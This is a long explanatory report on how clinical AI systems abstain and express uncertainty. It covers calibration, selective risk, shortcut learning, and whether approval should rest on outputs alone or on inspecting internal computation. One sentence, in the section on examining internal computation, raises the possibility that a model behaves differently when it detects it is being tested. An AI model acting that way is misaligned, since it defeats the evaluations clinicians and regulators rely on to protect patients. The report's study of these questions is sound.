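# Abstention and expressed uncertainty in clinical AI: what should decide whether a system is deployed

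## What it means for a clinical AI system to abstain

A clinical AI system is software that takes in medical data, such as a scan, a set of blood results or a patient's typed question, and returns a finding, a prediction or advice. It abstains when it does not answer the question it received. For example, a parent might ask a chatbot how much ibuprofen to give a feverish child without mentioning the child's weight or age. The right dose depends on the child's size, so even a system with extensive training in pharmacology could not determine it from the question alone. The system should ask for the child's weight. If it named a dose instead, that dose might happen to suit the child, but the parent would have no way of knowing.

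Hospitals and regulators have to decide how much a system's ability to abstain or express uncertainty should count when they choose which systems to deploy. One option is to set a behavioural standard, which considers only the system's outputs and their consequences. Another is to examine the computation that produces the uncertainty. Several key terms need careful definition because writers use them in conflicting senses.

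### The forms it takes

A system can convey doubt in several ways. It can attach a probability to a finding (pneumonia, 70%), list several possible diagnoses when the doctor expected one, or hedge in words ("this is probably viral"). It can also ask a clarifying question, refuse to answer, or defer, which means passing the case to a named person or service such as the on-call radiologist. Clarifying questions, refusals and deferrals count as abstention because they leave the original question unanswered. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026), a study from Stanford University, treats much the same group of responses as safer when a language model has too little information to reach a conclusion.

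A system that attaches a probability or a hedge to its answer has not abstained, because the doctor still gets a finding and has to decide how far to rely on it. A set of possible diagnoses can count as an answer or an abstention, depending on what the doctor asked. Three candidates are an answer if the doctor wanted a list of things to rule out, but not if the doctor asked whether to start antibiotics tonight.

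*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines abstention more broadly. It treats abstention as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty and cautious answers with a disclaimer, scored from 0 to 1 with partial abstention in between. This suits chatbots, which can decline to answer and still guess in the same sentence. But it fits awkwardly with the usual measures, which count each case as either answered or withheld.

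Hedged wording is also hard to interpret. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* tested whether language models would put numbers on the verbal probability terms that doctors use with patients, and the models often gave none. When they did, the numbers were closer to lay people's interpretations than to clinical guidelines. A patient may therefore interpret "unlikely" in a system's output differently from the committee that wrote the guideline.

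A system can also withhold an answer that it could give correctly. The lethal dose of a common painkiller is known, for example, but a system may refuse to give it because of what the person might do with it. *When silence is safer*, a review of language-model abstention in healthcare, calls this safety-driven abstention and separates it from uncertainty-driven abstention, where confidence in the answer is low. Evaluators can check an uncertainty-driven abstention by asking whether the withheld answer would have been wrong. Safety-driven abstention needs a different test, because the reason to refuse doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. From here on, the subject is uncertainty-driven abstention. Wen and colleagues distinguish questions that nobody could answer as asked, like the ibuprofen question, from questions that a particular model is likely to get wrong.

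### Where an uncertainty signal comes from

A system needs an uncertainty signal to abstain on the right cases. This can be any number, word or set of options that indicates how likely an answer is to be wrong. The easiest signal to obtain is the probability that a classifier already produces. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, a probability near 0.5 indicates doubt, and one near 0 or 1 indicates confidence.

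Disagreement among predictions can also indicate uncertainty. Developers can train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ, or run one model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. With a language model, they can ask the same question many times. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023) describes an early trial of this last method. The researchers drew 41 answers per question from a language model called Flan-PaLM and used the number that agreed as a measure of confidence. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy was as high as 82.5% when the model withheld the 45% of answers with the least agreement.

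A conformal prediction set is a list of candidate diagnoses that contains the true one at a rate the developer chooses in advance. The developer takes a batch of cases with known answers and works out from them how improbable a diagnosis must look before the list may omit it. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, an overview of such methods for medicine, write the guarantee as

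$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) = 1-\alpha ,$$

where $C(x)$ is the list for patient $x$, $y$ is the true diagnosis and $\alpha$ is the tolerated miss rate. A long list indicates doubt, and so does an empty one. The guarantee is an average over patients and need not hold for any particular patient. Kompa and colleagues liken it to quoting the average five-year survival for a cancer to somebody who wants to know their own chances.

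Users can also ask a language model to give its confidence in words or as a percentage. Developers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) to predict whether the answer will be right. Only people with access to the model's internals can build one.

### Doubt that more data would remove

Researchers also sort uncertainty by whether more data would reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, either because it was trained on too few cases or because the data do not determine which model is right. Kompa and colleagues give the example of a program that locates organs on MRI scans and is used on a patient with situs inversus, whose organs are mirrored. Including enough such patients in the training data would fix the problem. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and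 more cases of the same kind do not reduce it.

To illustrate the spread of a prediction, Kompa and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of a public heart disease dataset, fitted a simple risk model to each, and compared the models' predictions for two patients. The first patient's predicted risk averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points. The second's averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. Most predictions for the first patient are fairly close to even chances, so most of the remaining doubt is plausibly aleatoric, meaning that only some people with that age, cholesterol and blood pressure have heart disease. The predictions for the second patient vary more, which makes the 65% figure itself uncertain, and Kompa and colleagues would flag that patient for more information before anyone makes a clinical decision.

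Whether more data would reduce the uncertainty depends on the kind of data. Data from ten thousand more patients would not settle the 55% case, but an X-ray of the heart's arteries might. A clinician who receives a case on which the system abstained would benefit from knowing whether the presentation was unfamiliar or a measurement was ambiguous, because the first calls for a colleague who has seen it before and the second calls for another test.

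### Coverage and selective risk

Suppose that a system gives each case $i$ a confidence score $s_i$ and answers only when the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. An answer that the system lets through is an accepted answer, and a case on which it abstains is a withheld case. Coverage is the share of all $N$ cases that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted answers only:

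$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau], \qquad \text{selective risk}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i\neq y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]} .$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the system's answer, $y_i$ is the truth, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

In a hypothetical example, a system reads 1,000 scans and misreads 80, an error rate of 8%. It withholds its answers on the 200 scans where its confidence is lowest. These include 60 of the 80 misreadings, so 30% of the withheld answers were wrong. The system still answers on 800 scans, which is 80% coverage, and 20 of those answers are wrong, so selective risk is 20/800, or 2.5%. If it had chosen the 200 scans at random, it would on average have withheld 16 misreadings and let 64 through, and selective risk would have stayed at 8%.

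| What the system does | Accepted answers | Wrong among accepted | Selective risk | Wrong among withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every scan | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | none withheld |
| Withholds 200 at random (average result) | 800 | 64 | 8% | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Withholds the 200 least confident | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 60 of 200 (30%) |

The system had read the other 140 withheld scans correctly. Withholding a correct reading is over-abstention if the reading would have been useful. The 2.5% covers only the scans that the system answered, and the outcome for the remaining 200 depends on who reads them and how well. The figure also comes from a single sample. A buyer who wants an assurance would ask for the certified coverage, which is the largest coverage at which the developer can show, with stated statistical confidence, that selective risk stays under a chosen limit.

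Moving the threshold traces a risk-coverage curve, which Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, treat as the full performance profile of a system that can abstain. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, give several points on such a curve for a model that their company built to choose among listed options, tested on a general, non-medical benchmark. When every answer was accepted, 18.5% were wrong. At a threshold of 0.8, the model kept 68% of its answers, and 5.0% of those were wrong. At 0.9, it kept 56%, with 2.6% wrong. These figures imply that about 61% of the answers withheld at 0.9 would have been right.

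A threshold sits outside the model, and whoever runs the system can change it without retraining the model. Allahyar and colleagues contrast a threshold with adding "I don't know" to the list of options and training the model to choose it. They call any case the threshold stops a "deferral", even when nobody receives it, which is a looser use of the word than in this report.

### Where to set the threshold

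The problem is older than clinical AI. In 1957, C. K. Chow wrote about machines that recognise printed characters, and in 1970 he published an analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) traces work on selective prediction back to him.

Chow's reject rule follows from costs. Let a right answer cost nothing, a wrong answer 1, and an abstention $\alpha$, somewhere between the two. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it costs $1-p$ on average, and withholding it costs $\alpha$. The system should therefore answer when

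$$1-p \le \alpha, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge 1-\alpha .$$

If sending a scan to a radiologist is a tenth as bad as misreading it, the system should abstain when its probability of being correct is below 0.9. This rule is optimal only when the true probabilities are known, and a clinical system has only estimates. This simple version also treats all errors as equally bad, but a missed tumour and a false alarm are rarely equally harmful.

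Half a century later, Kompa and colleagues argued that medical models must be able to say "I don't know", just as physicians who meet an unusual patient ask a colleague for a second opinion. Four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no mechanism for this. In their view, the model's reading could stay on the screen while the abstention alerted a human to look again.

### Calibration and discrimination

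Chow's rule needs a stated 90% to mean 90%. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right, and it is perfect when

$$P(\hat y = y \mid s = t) = t \quad\text{for every confidence level } t .$$

Evaluators usually summarise the departure from this as expected calibration error. They sort the answers into $B$ bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_b$:

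$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big| .$$

Discrimination is how well the signal ranks wrong answers below right ones. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and ask how often the right one has the higher score, counting a tie as half:

$$\text{discrimination}=P(s_{\text{right}}>s_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12 P(s_{\text{right}}=s_{\text{wrong}}) .$$

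This quantity is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, for telling right answers from wrong ones. A value of 1 means that every wrong answer ranks below every right one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A system can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. Suppose another system also misreads 80 of the 1,000 scans but attaches a confidence of 92% to every one of them. It is right on 92% of the scans, so its calibration error is zero. But its confidence is useless as a guide to abstention, because a threshold of 92% or less lets every scan through and a higher one stops them all. A hospital that wanted to withhold 200 scans would have to choose them at random, and the selective risk would stay at 8%.

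A model can also be overconfident and still give a useful signal for when to abstain. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), again on non-clinical tasks, compared a commercial model with two open ones. One of the open models, Gemma, had an average confidence of 93.6% but was right only 72.8% of the time. Its confidence still helped identify which answers to withhold. A hospital could use such a signal if it set the threshold from measured error rates rather than taking the percentages at face value.

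Developers often recalibrate inaccurate percentages, but this seldom improves abstention, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Many recalibration methods change the scores but keep their order, so the system still withholds the same 200 scans. Methods that round the scores into a few bins can make abstention worse, because the system has to choose at random among tied scans. In their experiments with CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday photographs, dividing the model's raw scores by a constant improved calibration but left selective performance largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks improved both.

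Rabanser and Papernot measure systems against an ideal ranking. In the 1,000-scan example, an ideal ranking would put all 80 misreadings among the 200 withheld cases and bring selective risk to zero, so the system's selective risk is 2.5 percentage points above the ideal. Better scoring could close some of that gap, but some may remain because a truly ambiguous scan doesn't contain the information the system needs to rank it correctly.

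A clinical model can be well calibrated on average and still be poor at telling who is ill. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*, tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-rays. MedFuse, a model that combines the two sources, had an average calibration error of about 2%, but the error was 49% among patients who actually had the condition. Part of that gap comes from how the error is measured. If a rare condition had a prevalence of 7%, a model that gave every patient a 7% risk would be perfectly calibrated overall, yet its error among the patients who have the condition would be 93%. The 49% is therefore weaker evidence of miscalibration than it seems, and may mostly reflect how poorly the model distinguishes patients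 who have the condition from those who don't.

Lechuga López and colleagues also found that withholding the least certain cases often failed to help. MedFuse's AUROC was 0.739 when it answered every case and averaged 0.705 over the range of thresholds. AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients with a condition above patients without it, so a lower AUROC does not necessarily mean a higher selective risk. It also becomes unstable when few sick patients remain among the accepted cases, and the data come from a single retrospective benchmark. Still, someone who saw only the 2% would have expected abstention to work for all 25 conditions.

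## The case for judging only what the system does

A hospital can calculate a system's coverage, selective risk, calibration and discrimination from its outputs and the true diagnoses, without knowing how the system arrives at its confidence scores. Defenders of a behavioural standard think measurements like these, together with evidence of patient outcomes, should decide whether a hospital deploys the system.

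### The argument from equal behaviour

The argument runs in three steps:

1. A clinical AI system helps or harms patients through its outputs, meaning the answers, uncertainty signals and abstentions that reach clinicians and patients.
2. Two systems that produce the same outputs on every case therefore do the same good and the same harm.
3. So a difference in their internal computation cannot, on its own, justify approving one and rejecting the other.

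Suppose two systems read the 1,000 scans from the earlier example. One uses a single network and the other averages five. Both abstain on the same 200 scans and misread the same 20 of the 800 they answer. If they also matched on every future scan, no patient would be better off with one than with the other, so a regulator who approved only the five-network system would not make any patient safer.

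"Outputs" has to include everything the clinician sees. If one system displays a heat map over the scan and the other doesn't, they behave differently, and under a behavioural standard the heat map can count in the first system's favour if doctors who use it make fewer mistakes. The argument also assumes that the systems are equal in other respects, such as price and the security of patient data.

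Vendors may keep their models secret, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) repeats a distinction between opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, by a lack of technical training, and by the scale of machine learning itself. Defenders point out that a hospital that cannot inspect a model can still run it on past cases. This argument concerns what hospitals can check now, though, and a hospital could also refuse to buy a model it is not allowed to inspect.

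Rules that name a method also go out of date. A rule that required developers to switch off random parts of a network and compare the results might suit an image classifier, but a hospital that reaches a language model only over the internet cannot do this. A vendor can also follow such a rule without achieving its purpose. If the rule required an average of five networks, the vendor could train five that were nearly identical. They would agree on almost every scan, including the ones they misread, so their disagreement would be of little use in deciding which answers to withhold. A rule that required a selective risk of at most 2.5% at 80% coverage would be harder to satisfy without achieving its purpose.

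### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors have long accepted treatments based on their results. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before they understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still not certain why it works.

Doctors have also done harm by trusting a plausible mechanism. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those people had higher rates of cancer and death than the control group.

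Defenders of a behavioural standard conclude that careful testing matters more than an explanation. If an opaque system finds more tumours than an interpretable one, a hospital that chooses the interpretable one will miss tumours the other would have found. The hospital owes patients some evidence of a benefit that makes up for the loss.

A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia seems to count against judging a system only by what it does. The model, a neural network, ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than patients in general, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care lowered their death rate. The researchers came to prefer a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it. Defenders of judging only what a system does reply that the network was right about who dies under usual care, but that it would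 be a mistake to use it to decide who needs care. They would approve a system only for the decision on which its developers had tested it.

The reply is sound, but it makes testing more demanding. The network would have scored well on past records, because the deaths in those records already reflected the intensive care. Exposing the danger through behaviour alone would require letting the network's predictions influence who was treated and then comparing the outcomes. Reading the weight on asthma is quicker and puts no patient at risk.

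### Reliability as a ground for trust

Durán and Jongsma give the behavioural view a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. People are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, medical staff may trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by a system because the system is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

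Developers can test a program's reliability by comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, and by varying the model to see whether a result depends on one of its simplifications. The record of earlier successes and failures and the judgement of experts are also evidence of reliability.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools shift the problem of trust to another algorithm. Suppose a skin cancer classifier comes with a second algorithm, which indicates that the first relied on the size, shape and colour of a mole. The doctor now needs a reason to trust the second algorithm, which may itself be biased or omit something important. A third algorithm to explain the second would have the same problem.

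But researchers can test an explanation tool like any other system, by comparing its output with the truth. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a comparison between radiologists and heat maps meant to show which parts of an X-ray influenced a model. The heat maps were consistently worse at locating signs of disease. That is a reason not to use them to locate disease, although a heat map that misses a lesion could still correctly show that the model relied on the wrong part of the image.

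Other critics doubt that explanations give the understanding they seem to give. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticize the use of explanations in health care, though their title leaves room for better methods. Beam also co-wrote the overview by Kompa and colleagues, which called for medical models to say "I don't know". The two positions are compatible, because outsiders can check whether a model abstains on the right cases without any explanation of how it does so. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues call what people gain from explanations that a second method constructs after the fact "ersatz understanding". Clinicians' own impressions are a poor guide too, since a study cited by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) found no correlation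 between how useful clinicians said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can make clinicians who work with a system more accurate. A defender of the behavioural standard can accept this, since a hospital can measure a gain in accuracy.

Durán and Jongsma, however, would admit evidence that a standard based on outputs alone would exclude. They would add transparency to the indicators of reliability, and at one point they call it necessary, though not sufficient. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. They would also consider expert judgement about how developers built a program. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), a later reply to critics, they accept that a measure of uncertainty could be one more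 indicator, but only in combination with others.

They also deny that a reliable result is enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a system correctly reports a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both have put the baby's safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) focus on this gap between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it, and still see reasons for fear. Because of this gap, a reliable answer can still lead to a bad decision, but the gap exists for interpretable systems too, so it does not favour inspecting the computation.

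### What a test on a sample can establish

The argument from equal behaviour concerns systems that match on every case, but a hospital only ever tests a sample. Suppose that the 1,000 scans are a random sample of the hospital's patients and that the two systems give the same output on all of them. If the systems really differ on a share $d$ of cases, the chance of seeing no difference in the sample is $(1-d)^{1000}$. That chance falls to 5% when

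$$d = 1-0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003 .$$

The hospital can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the systems differ on no more than about 3 scans in 1,000. If it reads 100,000 scans a year, up to about 300 could still get different outputs. Those 300 might all come from one small group, such as patients with mirrored organs. The calculation no longer applies if the hospital buys a new scanner or its mix of patients changes.

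So the argument holds for two systems that behave identically on every patient, but no hospital can know that it has such a pair. Information about how each system computes its outputs might help the hospital guess how each will behave on patients outside the sample. Defenders of judging only what the system does can agree and still ask for proof that systems with the favoured computation fail less often on new patients. Much of the disagreement then depends on the empirical question of whether inspecting the computation predicts failures that further testing would miss.

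The comparison with drugs also has limits. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to a drug or a comparison treatment by chance, so they can attribute a difference in outcomes to the drug. A test on stored scans measures how often the system is right, and patients might do no better even if it is right more often than their doctors. Researchers can also run randomised trials of AI systems, and defenders of the behavioural standard want trials that measure what happens to patients.

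Software updates are harder to deal with. An aspirin tablet contains the same drug as it did in the trial, but a vendor can replace a model overnight and keep the product's name. A trial of the old version may then provide little evidence about the new one. The setting matters too. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology, a system that advised on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Defenders usually reply that hospitals should keep measuring a system's performance after they deploy it, and stop using it if its performance falls.

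### Three promises and how to check them

*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) sets out what such monitoring could involve and separates two kinds of trust. Clinicians gain intrinsic trust when they can interpret a system's outputs and the outputs fit their own reasoning. Extrinsic trust rests on evidence that the system works reliably for different patients under real conditions. Kelly thinks that clinicians need intrinsic trust before they will engage with a system, but that extrinsic trust should decide whether a health system deploys it.

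Under Kelly's proposal, developers make three promises. They form a professional agreement and do not settle who is legally liable.

| Promise | What the system should do | Evidence | Possible responses to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Give probabilities that match outcomes | Performance measures such as sensitivity, calibration error, and plots of stated confidence against observed frequency | Recalibrate or retrain, investigate the cause, suspend |
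| Scope and equity | Work consistently across groups within a stated population | The same performance measures and calibration plots for each group | Recalibrate, exclude a group from the stated scope, suspend |
| Shift and uncertainty | Signal more doubt on unfamiliar cases and defer when appropriate | Negative log-likelihood, and either predictive entropy or the abstention rate | Retrain, test again, revise the stated scope, suspend |

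The vendor produces the evidence, and the health system's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it. They repeat the checks every year, when the mix of patients changes, and when the vendor updates the model, which directly addresses the worry about software updates. A breach is a material departure from the system's performance at deployment or at its last approved update. Many of the measures have no accepted limit, so Kelly leaves each health system to set its own. One option is to treat any statistically significant rise in calibration error as a breach.

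Kelly illustrates the promises with PrISM, a prototype that screens referrals to Internetpsykiatrien, Denmark's national online mental health service, for mild to moderate depression and anxiety. Kelly and colleagues had developed it with questionnaire and demographic data from 1,068 patients. Its calibration error, on a measure for more than two categories, was 4.10%. For scope and equity, deployment would depend on whether performance in each subgroup, for example by sex or presenting problem, stayed close to overall performance. To illustrate the promise about shift, Kelly added noise to the data. Negative log-likelihood rose while accuracy stayed roughly constant, which Kelly interprets as showing the model's loss of confidence. PrISM could abstain whenever its uncertainty exceeded the 95th percentile of the validation cases, and the clinic could track how often that happened.

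There is a difficulty with using negative log-likelihood in this way. If a model gives probability $p_k$ to each category $k$, and the patient's true category is $y$, then

$$\text{negative log-likelihood}=-\ln p_y, \qquad \text{predictive entropy}=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k .$$

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to depression and 10% to anxiety. The entropy is 0.33 whichever condition the patient has. The negative log-likelihood is 0.11 if the patient has depression and 2.30 if the patient has anxiety, so a clinic cannot calculate it until it knows the diagnosis. The clinic can use negative log-likelihood in a yearly review, but a system that has to abstain when a referral arrives needs entropy or some other signal that is available before the diagnosis is known. Negative log-likelihood also rises when a model assigns more probability to its wrong answers, so a rise does not necessarily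 mean that the model expressed more uncertainty. If accuracy does hold steady as the data get noisier, extra abstentions would not be a response to extra errors, and many of them could be over-abstention.

Kelly's list of evidence also leaves out selective risk. A system that withholds scans at random can have perfect calibration and the same abstention rate as one that withholds the scans it is most likely to misread, so neither measure would show that it makes more errors on the scans it answers. A percentile threshold doesn't guarantee a particular error rate either. In the 1,000-scan example, a threshold at the 95th percentile would withhold 50 scans. Even if all 50 were misreadings, 30 of the other 950 answers (3.2%) would still be wrong. Kelly offers the list as a minimum, so a hospital could add selective risk to it.

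Because PrISM is interpretable by design, the vignette doesn't show clinicians relying on a system that nobody can understand. The figures also come from past patients, so they show how a clinic might measure the promises but not whether monitoring would catch a failure in time.

Small groups are the hardest to monitor, and Kelly acknowledges that some may be too small to analyse. Suppose a hospital receives 20 scans a year from one group of patients, and the system's error rate in that group triples from 8% to 24%. A one-sided test at the usual 5% level would detect the increase only after five or more misreadings, and in 46% of years there would be fewer than five.

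## The case for examining the internal computation

Defenders of a behavioural standard concede that a hospital can test only a sample of cases. Their critics start from this limit and argue that a hospital should also learn how a system arrives at its answers and its confidence. They give four reasons: tests miss some failures, the right response to a system's uncertainty depends on the source of that uncertainty, a language model's words can be a poor guide to its internal signals, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

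### Shortcuts that a test can miss

A neural network learns whatever features of its training data predict the diagnosis. When those features have no causal link to the diagnosis, researchers call this shortcut learning. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) gives hospital-specific markers and differences in image resolution as examples of such features.

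Detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays is one case where this can harm patients. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) explains that popular collections of chest X-rays include many images taken after treatment, with the tube in view. A network trained on these images can learn to find the tube, which is easier to see, instead of the collapsed lung.

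Suppose that 70 of the 100 patients with a collapsed lung in a test set already have a drain. A network that detected only drains would identify those 70 patients, and the hospital would record a sensitivity of 70%. In the emergency department, where patients arrive before treatment, the network would identify none. Abstention might not help, because the network could classify a lung without a drain as normal with high confidence. Anyone who knew that the network relied on drains could have predicted this failure without testing it on emergency patients.

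There are many other shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the site where an X-ray was taken, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, surgeons' ink marks on the skin, and the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Models can also predict a patient's race from images in which human experts see no sign of it, so developers can't expect to spot every shortcut by eye.

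Those who would judge a system by its behaviour alone say that a suspected shortcut should be tested behaviourally. The hospital could measure sensitivity separately in patients without a drain. Developers could also change the image and see whether the answer changes. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a model that edits real chest X-rays for this purpose, and its results suggest that leading diagnostic models may use shortcuts. A cruder test is to remove the image altogether. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi did this in *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) with models that answer questions about medical images. These tests can also measure how much harm a shortcut does. Existing interpretability tools can identify shortcuts but cannot quantify their effect on performance, according to *RoentMod*.

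But somebody has to suspect the shortcut before they can test for it. *Preventing Shortcut Learning* says that tracking every misleading feature in medical data is impractical, partly because hospitals record information about their images inconsistently. A hospital whose records don't show who had a drain can't easily compare patients with and without one. A heat map that highlighted the drain would show developers which test to run, even if it couldn't show how many patients the system would miss.

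### What kind of doubt it is

The second argument concerns what happens after a system abstains. Suppose it withholds its readings of two scans because it gives each a 50% probability of a tumour. The first patient has mirrored organs, which were rare in the training data, and a specialist could quickly tell whether there is a tumour. In the second scan, a faint shadow could be a tumour or a scar, and no available test can tell them apart, so the doctor and patient have to decide whether to operate or wait without knowing which it is. The two cases need different next steps despite the equal probabilities, because the first doubt is epistemic and the second is aleatoric.

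Developers who average several networks have a way to estimate the two kinds separately. If $M$ networks give the predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$, with average $\bar p$, and $H$ is the entropy of a prediction, then

$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{doubt within each network}}+\underbrace{\Big[H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)\Big]}_{\text{disagreement between networks}} .$$

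They usually treat the first term as aleatoric and the second as epistemic. If each of four networks gives a 50% probability of a tumour, the total entropy is 0.693, and none of it comes from disagreement. If two networks give 99% and two give 1%, the average probability and total entropy are the same, but 0.637 of the entropy comes from disagreement. A clinician who saw only the average could not tell the two situations apart.

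In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often move together. *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in language-model agents, cites an ensemble trained on everyday photographs in which the two were almost perfectly correlated. It also cites evidence that aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic estimates, which are supposed to serve that purpose. If both estimates rise on the same scans, a clinician can't use them to decide which scans to send to a specialist.

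The estimates can also be wrong in a way that matters for referral, because an error could make a case look unresolvable when a specialist could have settled it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, a different paper with the same short title, argue that common methods overstate aleatoric uncertainty and understate epistemic uncertainty when they ignore a model's bias. For example, if none of the four networks had seen mirrored organs, all four might agree for the wrong reason. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) shows a related failure on artificial data, where the estimate of epistemic uncertainty was too low where the noise was greatest.

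Larger networks may not solve this. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites work in which the epistemic estimate vanished as networks grew. However, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) claims to separate epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty, or ambiguity, by estimating the first from disagreement and learning the second separately. Its epistemic estimate tracked the model's errors, while its aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. Separation may therefore be possible with a purpose-built model, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a vendor's two uncertainty estimates measure different things.

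The categories themselves may be part of the problem. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two concepts. For the heart patient with a predicted risk of 55%, calling the uncertainty aleatoric would be misleading if it discouraged the doctor from ordering an X-ray of the arteries.

Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, proposes combining explanation with uncertainty, so that a system traces its uncertainty to a source and suggests what to do next, such as another test or a review. A surgeon who sees an uncertain region on a scan, for example, may want to know whether the doubt comes from too little data on similar patients, a flaw in the image, or variation in the model. An explanation of this kind would be more useful than a bare percentage, but it depends on methods that separate the kinds of uncertainty.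 Fan reports no trial of the proposal and acknowledges that there is no established way to evaluate the explanations.

A behavioural standard could cover much of this. The system could label each case it abstains on as "unfamiliar" or "ambiguous", and the hospital could send a sample of both to specialists and count how often the specialists reached a diagnosis. If they diagnosed the unfamiliar cases no more often than the ambiguous ones, the labels would not be helping with referral, even if the computation behind them was principled. The argument is a good reason to expect more from systems than an abstention, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to inspect the network.

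### What a model says about its confidence

A chatbot's user usually sees only the text it generates. If it writes "I am 95% confident", that figure is also generated text, and it can differ from other signals in the same model. One is the token probability, which some vendors let customers retrieve. It is the probability the model assigns to the next piece of text, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice answer. Another signal is the output of a probe trained on the model's activations.

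Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine language models 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100 for every model, and in all nine, token probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

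The difference would matter to a hospital that used a threshold to decide which answers to accept. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine models, answered 89% of the questions correctly. The published rates imply that a threshold on token probability would have accepted about 72% of its answers, with 2% of those wrong. A threshold on stated confidence would have accepted about 62%, with 5% wrong. The researchers chose both thresholds on the same questions they used to measure the results, so the error rates on new questions could be higher. The models also date from 2024, and multiple-choice exam answers are easier to score than free-text advice.

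In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) studied newer models and a decision closer to clinical practice. They gave each model a patient's history, sometimes with examination findings, scans or other tests, and asked whether it had enough information to answer correctly. They compared the model's stated confidence with the probability it assigned to answering rather than seeking more information. Neither signal was consistently better. They then trained the model so that this probability matched how often it succeeded with the same information, and discrimination improved.

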